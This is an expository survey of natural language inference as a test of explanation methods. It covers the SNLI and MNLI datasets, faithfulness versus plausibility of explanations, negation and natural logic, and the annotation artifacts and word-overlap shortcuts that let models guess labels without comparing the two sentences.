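# Natural language inference as a test of explanation methods: negation and reasoning across two sentences

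## The inference task and what an explanation of a prediction claims

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a program takes one sentence, the premise, as true and judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true given the first. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must then be true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must then be false. If the hypothesis could be either true or false, the pair is neutral. Older work calls this task recognising textual entailment.

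The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," since no dog can run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may not be puppies and the premise mentions no stick. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowd workers these sentences as examples of what to write.

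"Must" is looser here than in logic. The workers could use what they knew about the world, so the labels record what an ordinary reader would conclude. Contradiction also requires assuming that both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both report the same sinking. Without that assumption, almost nothing contradicts anything, but Bowman and colleagues point out that if people always make it, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch. They solved this by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

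### The two large datasets

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Nearly all its premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of captions for about 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw captions without the photographs. For each caption, they wrote three new ones as hypotheses: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Writing them to fit given labels kept the three labels balanced, but it also left habits of wording in the hypotheses from which a model can guess the label.

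For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, so each of these pairs had five labels, including the author's. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, and the majority label became the "gold" label. All five matched for only 58%. Neutral pairs caused the most disagreement.

Captions mostly describe visible scenes in short sentences, so questions of time, belief or obligation hardly come up in SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, to fill that gap. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English. Five genres supply the training data: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test sets, so that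 researchers can check a model on unfamiliar kinds of text. They are the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and a magazine about language.

The 387 workers again wrote one hypothesis per label, following instructions adapted to the genre. The premises average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI, and the pairs can be subtler. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The gold label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment, which is also plausible.

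### From a sentence pair to label scores

Much of the research on explaining NLI predictions has used fine-tuned classifiers like BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *BERT*. The program splits both sentences into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the sentences. Each token becomes a vector that also encodes which sentence the token came from. Layers of self-attention then update every token's vector using all the others, so the vector for a word in the hypothesis can include information from the premise, and vice versa.

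After the last layer, the vector of the opening marker, *C*, stands for the whole pair. Fine-tuning adds a single new matrix, *W*, with one row per label, and the label probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top}).$$

Multiplying *C* by the three rows gives three raw scores, or logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Training on labelled pairs adjusts *W* and the rest of the network together. The larger BERT model reached 86.7% accuracy on MNLI in 2018. Later fine-tuned models passed 90%. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists 91.1% for DeBERTa Large and 92.2% for T5.

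A prompted language model, which has no such matrix, predicts the next token of a text that contains the instructions and the sentence pair. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) uses a prompt with the instruction to output "exactly one word" from the three label names, which yields a label but no scores. To get scores, researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) presented the labels as lettered choices, computed the probability of each letter and took the most likely one as the prediction. The Llama and Mistral models they tested did poorly on most NLI datasets with no solved example in the prompt, and far better with one. Dikaios and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models and found that the label of the single solved example shifted accuracy for most of them, with an entailment example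 working best. A prompted model's prediction therefore depends partly on text outside the premise and hypothesis.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) computed label probabilities for seven open reasoning models from the first token of the answer, once without the reasoning and once after it. With the reasoning, accuracy rose for all seven models on SNLI pairs but fell for five of them on MNLI pairs. They then gave one model's reasoning to another. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for about 99% of the variation in final accuracy, and it hardly mattered which model read it. How the models spread probability over the other labels still depended mostly on the model. A label probability taken before the reasoning is therefore not the same quantity as the probability of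 the answer that follows it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives this caution about first-token scores in general.

An explanation of a prediction must specify what it explains. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) asks researchers to state which score and output they are explaining, how the output is generated, what they hold fixed, and which parts of the text may receive credit. For example, when a model translates "The dog is black" into French, the words "Le chien est" help to predict that "noir" comes next, while "black" accounts for its meaning. The same method can credit either, depending on how it is set up. When Nguyen scored every token available to a model answering 120 questions, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit and the question 25%. These figures do not show that the question mattered little, and anyone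 explaining an NLI label at the end of a chain of thought could misread the scores in the same way. A fine-tuned classifier avoids this problem because it reads one fixed input and gives three numbers.

### What each kind of explanation claims

One SNLI pair can illustrate all the kinds of explanation. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick," the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," and the label is contradiction. Suppose a model predicts the label correctly and someone asks why.

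The most common kind of explanation gives each word a score, called an attribution. "Holds" and "empty-handed" might score high and "black" near zero. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, surveys the ways to compute these scores: deleting or masking words and observing how the prediction changes, measuring how sensitive the output is to each word's vector, or fitting a simpler model to the original's behaviour near this input. The scores amount to a claim that some words mattered more than others to this prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that such methods also rely on the assumption that words contribute independently, which the paper does not necessarily endorse. This assumption looks especially doubtful for NLI, since "empty-handed" creates a contradiction only if the other sentence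 has someone holding something.

Other methods score links between two words or two phrases, such as "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". The claim is that the model used the two together. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) argue in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* that NLI needs explanations of this kind, because the reasoning connects phrases in different parts of the input.

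An explanation can also point to the training examples that pushed the model towards its answer, rather than to words in the test pair. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, estimate how leaving an example out of training would change the prediction. A high score for a training pair means that the model should be less confident in its answer without that pair.

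Accounts of a network's internal computation aim to "describe individual features" and connect them into a causal circuit, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Such an account might be that a certain group of neurons represents the clash between holding a stick and having empty hands, and that changing their activity would change the label. This claim is more specific than a word score and can be wrong in more ways.

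The last kind of explanation is a reason written in ordinary sentences. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected such reasons from people for all of SNLI in *e-SNLI*. For this pair, the worker wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." When a person writes that sentence, it justifies the label and makes no claim about any model. If a model produces the same sentence, readers will naturally take it to mean that this consideration led to the prediction. It may not have, and systems that predict first and explain afterwards choose the label before they generate the reason.

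### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, which in practice often means how well it matches the reasons they would give themselves. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right or the explanation faithful.

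Another SNLI pair has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." All five annotators chose contradiction. Suppose a classifier does too, with the explanation that a man who is inspecting a uniform must be awake. Camburu and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that "sleeping" occurs mostly in contradictory hypotheses in SNLI, and that a model that never sees the premise gets 67% of the test labels right. A classifier that has learned this pattern would answer "contradiction" to "The man is sleeping" after almost any premise. It would give the same answer if the premise were "A man is lying in bed with his eyes closed, snoring," although the answer should change if the classifier were relying on the stated reason. The explanation is therefore a good argument about the sentences but a false description of the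 model. Highlighting only the word "sleeping" would describe the model better, though most readers would think it a poor explanation.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which Camburu warns against this confusion, saying that a correct argument for the answer is "independent of a model decision-making process."

People therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations make users more accurate does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better with the system than without it, even though the highlights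 would reveal nothing true about how the model works. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in legal settings, such as when a judge reads the reasons given for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a usable definition: an attribution is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, provided that training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Changing the premise in the example above comes close to meeting this condition because the new premise is an ordinary sentence, whereas deleting words from a sentence is more doubtful. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness. Every explanation loses something by simplifying the model, and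 what matters in practice is how much it loses and on which inputs.

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared eight ways of scoring words on NLI and found that the methods that did best on plausibility were not the ones that did best on faithfulness. Someone who chose the method with the most natural-looking highlights would therefore not have chosen the best one for finding out what the model was doing.

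### Why inference and not sentiment

In sentiment classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, a single word like "dull" or "delightful" often indicates the label. A method that can only highlight single words will therefore look good on this simpler test, but it can fail in NLI. "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager" but not "The manager encouraged the secretary," although both hypotheses contain exactly the same words. One has to compare the premise with each hypothesis to see whether they agree on who encouraged whom.

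Han and colleagues tested whether this makes a practical difference. They trained one BERT classifier on 10,000 sentiment examples and another on 10,000 MNLI pairs, then compared word scores with influential training examples on both tasks. For sentiment, the two methods broadly agreed, since training examples that contained the test sentence's highest-scoring word tended to be more influential. For NLI, such examples tended to be less influential. They then deleted one word from each test input and recomputed its most influential training examples. In sentiment, as expected, deleting the word that most supported the prediction changed the list most, and 65% of the top 0.1% stayed on it. In NLI, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list most, and only 33% stayed.

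The samples were small (50 sentiment sentences and 30 sentence pairs), and the pairs came from HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on word overlap. A disagreement between two methods also can't show which one is wrong. Still, someone who had tested only the sentiment sentences would have concluded that the two methods confirm each other.

NLI also had practical advantages. It needs only a few labels, and Williams and colleagues argued that success at it requires no hard machine learning beyond representing what sentences mean. e-SNLI also gave researchers human explanations to measure plausibility against. Its annotators first highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote a reason that used at least half of them. They did this once for each training pair and three times for each validation and test pair.

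Developers of large language models have mostly stopped reporting NLI results. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that, of the major releases, only GPT-3's had included them, although the datasets still separated stronger models from weaker ones. They also read 40 MNLI pairs on which Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, disagreed with the dataset's label, and found some room for interpretation in every one. An explanation of such an apparent error may therefore show that the model's reading was reasonable.

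## Why the answer depends on both sentences, and how negation changes it

The label for the hypothesis "A woman is outside walking" depends on the premise. It follows from "A woman is walking down the street." It contradicts "A man is walking down the street" if both sentences describe the same person. It is neutral given "A person is walking down the street," because the person could be a man. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (2024) uses the last two premises to show why swapping words is an unreliable way to generate training pairs with a chosen label. Changing "man" to "woman" in the hypothesis produces a contradiction when the premise mentions a man, but a neutral pair when it mentions only a person.

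Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, produced sets like this from real SNLI pairs. They asked crowd workers to rewrite each premise twice, once to fit each of the other two labels, without changing the hypothesis or making unnecessary edits. Other workers then checked the labels. Counting the original pair, every hypothesis in this data occurs once with each label, so the hypothesis alone can't be used to predict the answer.

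Some of the edits are tiny. A premise in which a girl "has a tennis ball in her left pocket" entails "A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket," but the pair becomes neutral once the worker cuts the mention of the pocket. In another pair, a premise about a man standing on a river bank is neutral toward the hypothesis "He is fishing." Adding "with only a camera" to the premise makes the pair a contradiction. A reader has to infer that the man has no rod, because "camera" and "fishing" are not opposites.

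### Negation as a product of two signs

Negation is the simplest case of reasoning across both sentences, because a single "not" can reverse the label while the rest of the pair stays the same.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| John visited the museum. | John visited the museum. | Entailment |
| John did not visit the museum. | John did not visit the museum. | Entailment |
| John visited the museum. | John did not visit the museum. | Contradiction |
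| John did not visit the museum. | John visited the museum. | Contradiction |
| John did not visit the museum. | John visited the library. | Neutral |

A sentence's polarity is +1 if it affirms the event and −1 if it denies it. In the four museum pairs, multiplying the two polarities gives +1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction. The library pair needs one more term. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, write the whole rule as

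$$r = m\,p_1 p_2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the polarities of the premise and the hypothesis, and $m$ is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. A result of 0 means neutral. In the library pair $m$ is 0, so deleting "not" from the premise changes nothing. Doan and colleagues propose the rule as an account of what language models compute, but it is useful here simply because it gives the right labels.

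The word "not" is a compositional cue, meaning that it favours neither label by itself. Adding it to the hypothesis turns entailment into contradiction if the premise is affirmative, and contradiction into entailment if the premise is negative. A model that scores each sentence separately and adds the scores cannot reproduce this pattern. Suppose the affirmative and negative premises have scores $a$ and $a'$, the affirmative and negative hypotheses have scores $b$ and $b'$, and a positive total means entailment. For the entailment pairs, $a+b$ and $a'+b'$ must be positive, so the sum of all four scores must be positive. For the contradiction pairs, $a+b'$ and $a'+b$ must be negative, so the same sum must be negative. No scores can meet both conditions, which makes these four pairs a hard case for explanation methods that score single words.

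The term $m$ is hard to determine in ordinary text, because someone has to judge whether two descriptions refer to one event. Doan and colleagues require the same subject, verb and object, which works for their artificial sentences about named people and places. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) point out that Kennedy's murder cannot have happened in both Texas and Washington, since there was only one. But two reports of attacks on Iraqi soldiers in different places probably describe different attacks. Similarly, "John visited the museum" and "John visited the library" are compatible because he could have gone to both. Present-tense versions would contradict each other if both sentences described one photograph, as in SNLI. The table's negative premise avoids this problem, because John could be at the library and not the museum whether or not the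 two sentences describe the same event.

Other contradictions also depend on whether the two sentences describe the same thing. In a collection of 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, de Marneffe and colleagues attributed 17.6% to negation and 29% to mismatched numbers. Different numbers contradict each other only if they measure the same thing. For example, saying that one moon of Pluto is 25 miles across doesn't contradict saying that Titan is 5,100 kilometres across.

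### Natural logic

The sign rule doesn't determine the label when two sentences are related but differ in content. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers," since flowers are plants. The reverse pair is neutral, because the children could be holding ferns. If "not" is removed from both sentences, the labels swap, because children holding flowers must be holding plants, but children holding plants may not be holding flowers. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) use this pair to illustrate monotonicity. In an ordinary affirmative context, the sentence with the narrower word entails the one with the broader word, and "not" reverses the direction.

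MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, turn this observation into a general method. Natural logic, which dates back to Aristotle's syllogisms, works on sentences nearly as they stand instead of translating them into formal notation. MacCartney and Manning distinguish seven relations between two expressions (words, phrases or whole sentences). The table below lists each relation, the NLI label it corresponds to when the expressions are whole sentences, and the relation that results from putting "not" in front of both expressions.

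| Relation of the first expression to the second | Example | Label between sentences | After "not" on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: same meaning | couch, sofa | Entailment | Equivalence |
| Forward entailment: narrower | crow, bird | Entailment | Reverse entailment |
| Reverse entailment: broader | European, French | Neutral | Forward entailment |
| Negation: exclude each other and leave nothing out | human, nonhuman | Contradiction | Negation |
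| Alternation: exclude each other but leave something out | cat, dog | Contradiction | Cover |
| Cover: overlap and leave nothing out | animal, nonhuman | Neutral | Alternation |
| Independence: none of the above | hungry, hippo | Neutral | Independence |

The change from alternation to cover is the least obvious. Nothing is both a cat and a dog, but a hippo is neither, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" are compatible.

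To compare two sentences, the method turns the premise into the hypothesis by single edits. For each edit it takes the relation between the old and new words, adjusts it for the context, and combines it with the result of the earlier edits. One of MacCartney and Manning's examples leads from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle":

1. Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation, so the sentences contradict each other at this point.
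2. Inserting "not" gives negation. Cats fall outside the dogs, and "not a dog" covers everything outside the dogs, so "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a dog."
3. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" gives reverse entailment, since "dog" is broader. Because the edit happens under "not," it becomes forward entailment. Two forward entailments in a row give a third, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

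Turning one sentence of a museum pair into the other takes at most one edit. If both sentences have the same polarity, they are identical and the relation is equivalence. Otherwise, the edit inserts or deletes "not", so the relation is negation and the label is contradiction.

The product of signs stops working when the premise is about flowers and the hypothesis is about plants. As in the museum example, the label is entailment when both sentences are affirmative and contradiction when only the hypothesis is negative. But both pairs with a negative premise are neutral, because children who are not holding flowers may or may not be holding some other plant. The effect of "not" therefore depends on which sentence contains it and on which of the two nouns is broader.

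Natural logic often loses information when it combines relations. For example, if no cats are dogs and no dogs belong to a third group of animals, that group could still be cats. When MacCartney and Manning combined randomly chosen relations, they lost all information about how the first and last terms were related after only five combinations on average. Their program, NatLog, reached 70% accuracy on the single-premise problems of FraCaS, a test suite organised by type of inference, and missed only one of the problems about quantifiers. On a set of longer and more natural texts, its accuracy was 59%, with only two possible labels. Many of those problems depended on paraphrase or on relations such as who works for whom, which the method does not cover.

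### What the negation applies to

A negation affects only the part of the sentence in its scope. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "the person who was at the talk wasn't happy" with "the person who wasn't at the talk was happy", which each contain one negation but make quite different claims.

Their NLI examples change "horse" in the premise to "racehorse" in the hypothesis. "The cowboy fell off a horse" leaves open whether it was a racehorse, so the pair is neutral. If both sentences say that he "did not fall off" the animal, the label becomes entailment. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse," the word "not" negates the fearing but not the fall, so the pair is neutral again.

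Two negations that both apply to the fall cancel out. "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" means that he fell, so the label for the racehorse version is neutral. In another premise, the cowboy "did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too ..." Only one of its two negations applies to the fall, so the label is entailment. A program that counted negative words would treat these two premises alike and get one of them wrong. She and her colleagues give a rule that works for all their examples, which is to reverse the relation between the nouns if exactly one negation applies to them.

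Quantifiers such as "no one" make events harder to match. "No one visited the museum" contradicts "John visited the museum," but the subjects differ, so the formula with $m$ wrongly gives neutral. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Natural logic derives the contradiction in two steps. "No one" applies to John, so the premise entails "John did not visit the museum," which contradicts the hypothesis.

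Quantifiers can also affect whether sentences with opposite words contradict each other. "Everyone was early" contradicts "Everyone was late," but "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can both be true. An explanation that only links "early" to "late" applies equally to both pairs, so it cannot account for their different labels.

Some verbs deny an event without any negative word. "John failed to visit the museum" has the same polarity as "John did not visit the museum." In *Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, 2006), the researchers classified 400 verbs by what they imply about the action that follows, both when the verb is affirmed and when it is negated. About a third carried some implication. Here are four of the patterns, applied to Ed closing a door:

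| Verb | Ed did this | Ed did not do this |
|---|---|---|
| manage to close the door | He closed it | He did not close it |
| forget to close the door | He did not close it | He closed it |
| refuse to close the door | He did not close it | Unknown |
| attempt to close the door | Unknown | He did not close it |

"Forgot to" implies that the action did not happen, and "did not forget to" implies that it did. "Refused to" also implies that the action did not happen, but "did not refuse to" leaves open whether it did. "Ed did not refuse to participate" may suggest that he took part, but the speaker can add that he was not even eligible. The grammar around the verb also matters. Both "Ed forgot that the door was closed" and "Ed did not forget that the door was closed" commit the speaker to the door being closed.

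These verbs can also be nested. In "Ed didn't manage to remember to open the door," the negation applies directly to "manage," not "remember," but the sentence still implies that Ed did not open the door. Nairn and colleagues compute such results from the outermost verb inwards. Each verb or "not" keeps, reverses or cancels the polarity it receives from above.

Words in the same sentence can be subject to different numbers of reversals. *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2008) uses the deliberately contrived premise "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans," which entails "James Dean didn't dance without pants." "Refused to" reverses the direction of entailment for "move," so the hypothesis may use the narrower word "dance." "Without" adds a second reversal for "blue jeans," so the hypothesis may use the broader word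 "pants." An explanation of the label based on matching words would need to get both directions right.

### Neutral pairs and missing information

When the worker cut the pocket from the tennis-ball premise, the pair became neutral because the hypothesis still mentioned a pocket and the premise no longer did. Many neutral labels result from a missing detail like this, so the words of the premise alone do not explain them.

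Ray Choudhury and colleagues required annotators explaining a neutral pair to find at least one phrase in the hypothesis with no counterpart in the premise, or a premise phrase broader than its counterpart. In the second case, the annotator at least has a premise word to mark. For example, the premise "An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" and the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" are a neutral pair because "person" could refer to a man or a woman. But "person" matters only because it is less specific than "woman."

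Camburu and colleagues let annotators highlight words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs, but required at least one highlighted word in each sentence for contradictions. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The annotator explained: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says neutral pairs were restricted because annotators easily fell into listing premise details that the hypothesis lacked. Such details are irrelevant because a premise can contain extra information and still entail the hypothesis.

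Deleting premise words is also a poor way to find the reason for a neutral label. Removing a detail from an affirmative premise usually weakens it, and a weaker premise cannot settle a hypothesis that the original left open. Changing the label normally requires adding something, such as the pocket. Negation creates exceptions because extra detail under "not" weakens the claim, so deleting the detail strengthens it. For example, "The children are not holding red flowers" is neutral towards "The children are not holding flowers," but deleting "red" turns the pair into entailment, so "red" is responsible for the neutral label.

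### What an adequate explanation has to show

Naming a true connection between two words is not enough to explain a label. Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park." The explanation omits how "no" changes the label from entailment to contradiction.

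For the premise "John did not visit the museum" and the hypothesis "John visited the museum," an adequate explanation has to show that both sentences concern the same visit, that "not" applies to that visit, and that the sentences therefore contradict each other. If it omits that the visit is the same, it would fit the library pair equally well, although "not" has no effect there. If it omits what "not" applies to, it cannot distinguish the cowboy who did not fall from the cowboy who did not fear anything. If it includes the matching event and the negation but not how they combine, it also fits the pair in which both sentences contain "not," whose label is entailment.

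How much an explanation must cover depends on the label. A single conflict establishes a contradiction, and a single unsupported detail rules out entailment, but entailment requires support for everything in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, they found an error rate of about 20% for entailment, compared with 9% for contradiction and 7% for neutral pairs, partly because annotators often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

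All of this explains why the label is correct, but a model may reach that label in another way, as the classifier that relied on the word "sleeping" did. An explanation method must therefore show the match, the scope and their combination when a model uses them, and must not add them when it doesn't. A method that only ranks single words could put "not" at the top both for a classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the premise contains "not" and for one that compares the sentences, leaving its user unable to tell the two classifiers apart.

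## How models get the answer without comparing the sentences

A classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time on SNLI and MNLI. Two groups trained such hypothesis-only models and found that they did much better. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network that processes the words of the hypothesis in order.

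| Data | Most common label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The network's MNLI figures are for the development sets, and all other figures are for test sets. The more elaborate model gained only two or three points, so most of the information about the label in the hypothesis must be in its individual words and short phrases.

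Poliak and colleagues tried the same thing on eight other datasets, and on six of the ten in total, their model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, which covers the properties of people and things in an event, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences. Some of that success came from knowledge of the world. The model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected "The campaign was sentient," and neither judgment requires a premise. SNLI's hypotheses are different, because whether a woman is outside walking depends on which woman the premise describes.

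### Writing habits that give the label away

These clues come from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each label. The table lists some of the words they found, the likely habits behind them, and examples from their poster on the work.

| Label | Typical words | Habit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least, some | Make the premise vaguer | Men and boys playing frisbee on grass: "People play frisbee outdoors." |
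| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, favourite, because | Add a detail or a reason | Athletes in a huddle: "They are huddled together because they are working together." |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or swap in something incompatible | A man in a red cap painting: "Nobody wears a cap." |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" makes an easy contradiction because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may also have suggested some of the habits. SNLI's workers saw the example with the two dogs in a field, which uses "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed hypothesis and the purpose clause "to catch a stick" in its neutral one.

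In the counts that Poliak and colleagues report for SNLI, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 84% of the occurrences of "no" are in contradictions. In the museum pairs, "not" favoured neither label. The difference arises because SNLI's premises are photo captions, which mostly affirm what the photograph shows. If the premise's polarity $p_1$ is nearly always +1, the rule $r = m\,p_1p_2$ reduces to $r = m\,p_2$, and for sentences about the same event the hypothesis's polarity determines the label. The rule for combining the two signs is still correct, but a model doesn't need it because the premise's sign hardly varies.

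In SNLI, none of the five words most typical of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses, and in MNLI the highest figure is 7.6%, so a hypothesis-only model needs many such clues. Length is one of them. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. About half of those with five or fewer are entailed, perhaps because workers often wrote entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise.

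To find out how much ordinary models gained from this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the pairs that fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). They tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

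Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily" on these clues. The gap supports that, although hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording. But a model that had learned only fastText's clues would have got nearly all the hard pairs wrong, so DIIN's score on them means it must have used the premise for many of them.

Deleting the easy pairs from the training data doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that pattern instead. A model also learns facts it needs from the easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal.

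### Matching words instead of meanings

Another shortcut uses the premise, but only to check whether it contains every word of the hypothesis, and answers "entailment" if it does. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that this rule gives the right label for 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data and the wrong one for only 261.

A model learns less from those 261 exceptions than one might hope. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. Together, the two shortcuts give the right label for the museum pairs with a negative premise. They fail when the negation applies to something other than what the hypothesis states. "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" entails that he fell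 off a horse, but the second shortcut gives "contradiction."

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set from templates. In its 30,000 pairs, the hypothesis always repeats words from the premise but follows from it only half the time. The pairs test three versions of the shortcut, each a special case of the one above it. The last column shows a BERT model's accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

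| A premise entails… | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| any complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would have scored 50%. When entailment was the right answer, the same model scored between 95% and 99%. It had learned to predict "entailment" almost every time, although its accuracy on MNLI was 84%. For pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor," it was never right.

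The sentences are somewhat awkward, and crowd workers averaged only 76% accuracy on a sample, against 97% for three linguists. But the workers did about equally well on both labels, so they weren't making the model's mistake. BERT also had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They conclude that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use this information.

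They tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs built like HANS to the training data. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, the results were mixed. In one run, the training pairs with passive premises were all non-entailments. The extra training apparently replaced one shortcut with another, since BERT then rejected every valid inference from a passive, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors." It had been getting these right before.

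### Stress tests with an empty clause

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sampled 100 mistakes made by a leading MNLI model. They attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to negative words that led the model to answer "contradiction". They then made new tests by extending every hypothesis in the MNLI development set with a clause that can't affect the correct answer. One version adds "and false is not true", which contains a negation. Another adds "and true is true", which only lowers the proportion of shared words.

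Adding "and false is not true" lowered the accuracy of the six models by an average of 23 percentage points, from about 70% to 47%. Naik and colleagues checked the errors and found that the models did not wrongly label more pairs as contradictions, as they would have if "not" pushed them towards that label. The additional errors were neutral labels, which suggests that the unfamiliar words mattered more than the negation. The clause without "not" supports this, since it lowered accuracy by about 17 points on its own.

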